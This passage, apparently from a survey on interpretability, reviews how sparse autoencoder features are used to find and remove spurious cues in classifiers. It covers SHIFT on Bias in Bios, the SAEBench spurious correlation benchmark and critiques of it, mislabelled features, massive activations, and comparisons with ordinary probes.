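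To show that the classifier uses water, researchers still need to change the water in the image or shift the activations along the probe's direction. Shifting the activations by the same amount in random directions shows how much any disturbance affects the classifier. Kumar and colleagues also recommend testing a network known not to use the cue. If removing the "water" direction from a classifier trained on balanced backgrounds also makes it misclassify the birds, that direction probably includes features of the birds themselves.

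## Sparse autoencoder features in place of neurons

Le and colleagues removed the neurons in a skin-lesion classifier that responded most to patches, but this barely helped because many of the remaining neurons responded to both patch and lesion. One proposed reason for such mixed neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so each neuron helps to represent several. Neural PCA can only partly separate these features, because it gives at most one component per neuron and keeps all components at right angles. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a much larger set of directions and uses only a few for each input. Researchers hope one of these directions will represent the patch alone, so a person can recognise it and switch it off.

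### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE is a small second network trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns the neurons' activations into a longer list of numbers, the SAE features:

SAE feature *i* = ReLU(sum over neurons *j* of (encoder weight *ij* × activation *j*) + constant *i*)

Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from this list:

rebuilt activation *j* = sum over SAE features *i* of (decoder weight *ij* × SAE feature *i*) + constant *j*

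The decoder weights of an SAE feature form its direction. Training minimises the following loss:

loss = sum of squared reconstruction errors + λ × sum of the SAE features

The second term pushes most SAE features to zero. A common alternative, TopK, drops this term and keeps only the *k* largest SAE features for each input.

Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 4 on a biography. The SAE has three directions of length 1. A and B are the two neurons themselves, and C is the mixture (0.6, 0.8), which represents feminine wording. The SAE can rebuild the activations exactly as 3A + 4B or as 5C. The penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours C. TopK with *k* = 1 would also require C, but with *k* = 2 both solutions are equally good.

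A person can search for spurious features by looking at the inputs that most activate each SAE feature, or by reading a label that a language model has written from such inputs. If the spurious cue is already known, a program can instead pick the SAE features that best predict it.

### SHIFT

The approach goes back to Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, who used SAE features to correct a biased classifier. They worked with Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies, and trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. Their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), has four steps:

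1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if each SAE feature were zero, and keep the SAE features with large effects.
2. Have a person inspect each of these and judge whether it is relevant to profession.
3. Set the irrelevant ones to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data.

Zeroing every SAE feature in turn would take too long, so the first step uses an approximation based on Integrated Gradients, which selected 67 features. For each one, the researchers read the passages that activated it most in a large text collection and the words whose probabilities changed most after ablation. They judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.

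The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender scores about 50% on this measure.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
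| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 SAE features removed, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

(Concept bottleneck probing trains a probe that sees only how similar a text's activations are to those for a list of concepts.)

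SHIFT removed most of the classifier's dependence on gender, and after retraining, the classifier performed about as well as one trained on balanced data. SHIFT needed no biographies of female professors or male nurses, because a person judged the SAE features by their meaning. Deep feature reweighting requires such counterexamples, and NeuronTune requires the mistakes they cause.

The researchers also planned to run SHIFT with neurons, but gave up because almost none of the neurons were interpretable. For the comparison in the table, they instead used gender labels to choose the neurons. This should have been an advantage, but the neuron baseline still did much worse than SHIFT.

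However, 55 neurons may have been too few to remove. In a grammar task from the same paper, fewer than 100 SAE features and error terms accounted for most of Pythia's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. The 55-neuron result shows that gender was concentrated in fewer SAE features than neurons, but some other set of neurons might still have worked.

Marks and colleagues write that SHIFT works even if nobody knows the unintended signal in advance. The procedure does not require that knowledge, but the researchers who judged the 67 SAE features had also planted the correlation with gender. Someone who did not expect a gender cue might have kept some of the 55 features they removed.

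The SAEs also failed to reconstruct between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations, and a cue in that part has no SAE feature for a person to inspect.

### Automating the search

Inspecting 67 SAE features by hand is feasible for one small classifier but slow for many. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated this inspection. A program selects the SAE features most related to gender, and a language model discards those it can't interpret. Scores with and without the language model filter had a correlation of 0.81, so the faster version without it gave similar results.

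*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) selects SAE features faster by training a sparse linear classifier on them. The method matched or slightly exceeded SHIFT's profession accuracy on Bias in Bios with three language models, using fewer SAE features and much less computing time.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned the automated version into a benchmark called Spurious Correlation Removal. They train a classifier on perfectly biased data, such as male professors and female nurses, or product reviews whose category coincides with their sentiment. A probe for the spurious feature then picks a fixed number of SAE features to set to zero, usually 20, and the score is

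score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

By this formula, SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86, and removing 55 neurons would score 0.44. Typical results on the benchmark are much lower. A widely used SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B scored 0.17 with 10 features removed and 0.35 with 500. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but SHIFT's success evidently doesn't guarantee similar results with other SAEs and selection methods.

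Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 SAEs of seven types. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general and specific SAE features at the same time, scored best. For most other types, the score fell as the number of SAE features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. They suspect that a large SAE splits a general concept into many specific ones, so removing 20 SAE features no longer removes gender.

In a related problem called absorption, an SAE with features for "woman" and "actress" can activate one fewer feature by keeping the "woman" feature off for the word "actress". Removing the "woman" feature would then leave the gender information in "actress" intact. In a real example, a feature for words starting with S might respond to 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%.

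### Can the benchmark rank SAEs?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), a co-author of SAEBench, advises against using that benchmark's spurious correlation test at all. He generated artificial activations from 16,384 known directions to measure how well 35 trained SAEs recovered them, then added a perfect SAE built from the true directions. With 10 SAE features removed, the test ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

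The trained SAEs' scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 with their true quality when the test removed 10 SAE features. The correlation fell to −0.64 when the test removed 500, so better SAEs tended to score worse. This may be because a good SAE stores the cue in a few features, so most of the 500 are unrelated to it, and removing them damages the core features.

On Gemma-2-2B, scores with 500 features removed fell during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. With 10 features removed, scores fell for two of the four SAEs tested.

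The audit casts doubt on Karvonen and colleagues' ranking of SAE types, though a gap as large as Matryoshka's may be real. It gives less reason to doubt SHIFT, because a person chose the SAE features and the researchers measured the classifier's accuracy in each group directly.

### Skin lesions and waterbirds

Most work on SAEs concerns language models. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (ESANN, April 2026), Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues present a method for image classifiers that leaves the classifier's weights unchanged. They train an SAE on the penultimate-layer activations, then use a few images labelled for the spurious cue to calculate how strongly each SAE feature correlates with its presence. They set the 1% of features with the highest correlations to zero and pass the reconstructed activations to the original last layer.

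The table gives worst-group accuracy with 25 or 200 labelled images from each of the four groups, compared with deep feature reweighting (DFR) on the same images.

| Network and data | Original | DFR, 25 | SAE, 25 | DFR, 200 | SAE, 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, ISIC | 33.5% | 20.6% | 74.9% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 67.9% | 78.4% | 83.3% | 83.4% | 83.6% |
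| AlexNet, ISIC | 38.6% | 47.0% | 52.8% | 66.1% | 58.9% |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2% | 58.4% | 41.2% | 57.0% | 50.3% |

The method works best when labels are scarce. On ISIC with ResNet-50, it more than doubled worst-group accuracy using 25 images per group, while DFR lowered it, probably because 100 images in total are too few to fit a new last layer. With 200 images per group, DFR matched the method on ResNet-50 and was clearly better on AlexNet.

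The labelled images can come from a single class. ResNet-50 reached 74.3% on ISIC using 25 benign lesions with a patch and 25 without. This makes sense because the SAE learns from unlabelled activations, and the labels only have to identify which features follow the patch. Using one class also prevents core features from correlating with the patch, a problem Delzer and Bender warned about for concept directions.

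These results are better than what Le and colleagues got by removing neurons from a ResNet-18, but the two experiments used different networks, versions of the data and rules for choosing what to remove. Ahsan and colleagues state that muting the original neurons would ruin performance, but they don't report testing this. Le and colleagues' experiment suggests otherwise, since removing neurons did little harm or good. Muting the 1% of neurons most correlated with the patch, or subtracting a learned patch direction as Pahde and colleagues did, would show how much the SAE contributes.

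The accuracy also stayed roughly flat until more than 70% of the SAE features were muted. The number of muted features therefore does not need tuning, but the flat accuracy means that most SAE features contributed little to the classification.

### A coffee feature that responds to coffins

SHIFT depends on people understanding what each SAE feature represents. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined public SAEs for the language model Llama 3.1 8B, whose labels another language model had written. Many labels fitted, but others did not:

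| Label | What the SAE feature responded to |
| --- | --- |
| "references to coffee" | the letters "coff", including in "coffin" |
| the word "Morocco" and related concepts | the letters "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
| exposure to hazards or influential experiences | the word "exposure", including in photography |
| drinks, particularly wine and coffee | words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not "coffee" alone |

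Steering the model confirmed the first of these. When the researchers suppressed the "coffee" feature in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin".

Some SAE features were active on more than 90% of all words and word fragments. One of them, labelled as references to climate change, was active on 96.67%. If such a feature had a large effect on a classifier of news articles, a person reading the label would suspect that the classifier relied on references to climate change. But removing the feature would change how the classifier processed nearly every article, whatever its subject.

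People make these same mistakes with neurons when they look only at top-activating examples, and using an SAE doesn't prevent them. SHIFT was somewhat better protected because it also looked at which words each SAE feature promoted.

Similar labels cause another problem. One layer had five SAE features about coffee. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases to match each label, but the features did not respond most strongly to their own terms. Someone trying to remove a coffee cue could not tell from the labels which feature to remove, and removing one might leave the cue in the others.

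The paper presents selected examples and does not estimate how common these failures are. But the examples show that a label needs checking on new text before anyone uses it to decide what a classifier should ignore.

### Massive activations

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes a problem with the numbers that researchers use to choose SAE features. Many language models produce massive activations, extremely large values in a few neurons at a few positions in the text, often the first. These values can be mostly independent of what the text is about. In the middle layers of the ten models studied, they caused 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the activations to lie along a single direction, the first principal component.

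An SAE trained with TopK can reconstruct this component in many ways. In the example with two neurons, suppose C is now the dominant direction. The SAE can represent the component as 5C or as 3A + 4B. In 3A + 4B, the parts of 3A and 4B that are perpendicular to C cancel. Setting A to zero leaves the perpendicular part of 4B, which has length 2.4. The reconstructed activations then point in the wrong direction, and the model's predictions may get much worse. A therefore looks important, even though it is an arbitrary part of one solution and another training run might have used different directions.

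To test whether SAE features are reproducible, Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same data from different random starting points. They ranked the features by how much removing each one raised the model's loss, then checked whether the top 50 had a close match in another run. In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random.

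Further evidence supports the explanation. In four of these models, removing only the sideways part of a top-50 SAE feature did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature.

The same component inflates the reconstruction score. Suppose it accounts for 99% of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it perfectly, but misses 30% of everything else. The SAE then fails to explain only 0.3% of the total. In general,

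unexplained share outside the component ≈ unexplained share overall / (1 − component's share of the variance)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the component unexplained. A spurious cue could easily lie in that unexplained third, and no SAE feature would reveal it.

A high reconstruction score and SAE features with large effects both look like signs that the SAE has found what the model uses. In the affected models, massive activations are a confound in the strict sense because they are a common cause of both, and we can learn little about the content of the text from either. A researcher looking for spurious features could therefore spend all their time on SAE features that exist only because of how the SAE happened to divide one large direction.

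Delisle and Tan say such importance rankings can be used to search for spurious features in classifiers, and cite SHIFT. But SHIFT's SAEs had a penalty on the size of the SAE features, and this penalty is smaller for 5C than for 3A + 4B. In the eight models where Delisle and Tan tested this type of SAE, between 95% and 100% of the top 50 recurred, so SHIFT was probably not badly affected. The two Gemma models, one of which SAEBench relies on, did not show the problem either.

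The researchers propose removing the dominant component before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards. In affected models, between 4% and 39.5% of the top 50 SAE features recurred without this correction, compared with between 73% and 99.5% with it. Across all SAE features, only 44% to 68% recurred with the correction. A list of spurious SAE features may therefore still depend partly on the random starting point, like the unstable selections of "hallucination neurons" in Cavus and colleagues' study.

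### Against neurons, directions and simple probes

SAE features have an advantage over single neurons in language models, as the comparison in SHIFT showed. Karvonen and colleagues also found that a language model given a written description of an SAE feature could predict when it would be active much more accurately than it could for neurons or PCA components. A probe using only one SAE feature also recognised concepts such as profession or sentiment more accurately than a probe using only one of the model's own activations.

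SAEs trained on a language model with random weights got only slightly lower interpretability scores than SAEs trained on the trained model. A clear description of a feature is therefore weak evidence that the network learned the concept, and even weaker evidence that the network uses it. The spurious correlation test, however, clearly separated the two kinds of SAE.

The advantage mostly disappears in comparison with an ordinary probe that can use all the neurons. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared such probes with probes trained on SAE features (SAE probes) on 113 classification tasks, using the activations of Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they chose the best method on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe did best on validation data in 14 tasks, but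 including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance on new data. Including them also didn't help when training data was scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes are less prone to spurious correlations, as they might be since each SAE feature is supposed to represent a single concept. On eight tasks where the new examples differed systematically from the training examples, for instance in language, the SAE probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

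To find out why, they tried a version of SHIFT's pruning on three of these tasks. One language model described the eight SAE features that differed most between the classes, and another ranked the descriptions by relevance. When the task was to detect the phrase "living room", the second model ranked "mentions of living rooms" first and an SAE feature for materials in scientific experiments last. Keeping only the top-ranked SAE feature raised the AUC by 0.024 for one task and 0.052 for another. For the third, recognising politicians among historical figures, the paper reports a rise of 0.077 after pruning but concludes that all eight SAE features were needed, so the change was presumably a fall. Pruning SAE features that look spurious can therefore help a little, but it can apparently also remove features the task requires.

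The researchers also used SAE features to find spurious correlations and poor-quality data in the data sets, but they got similar results with simple methods that did not use SAEs.

When someone can already label a cue, there is little reason to prefer an SAE to a probe or a learned direction, except perhaps when labels are as scarce as in Ahsan and colleagues' experiments. The case for SAEs is stronger for cues that nobody has thought of, because a probe then has nothing to train on. SHIFT is the strongest evidence for this, but it is one experiment on a very small model with a cue the researchers planted. A fair test would give people a biased classifier without naming the cue, and compare how often they find the cue using SAE features, PCA components or the network's most influential training examples. Neither Marks and colleagues nor Kantamneni and colleagues ran such a test.
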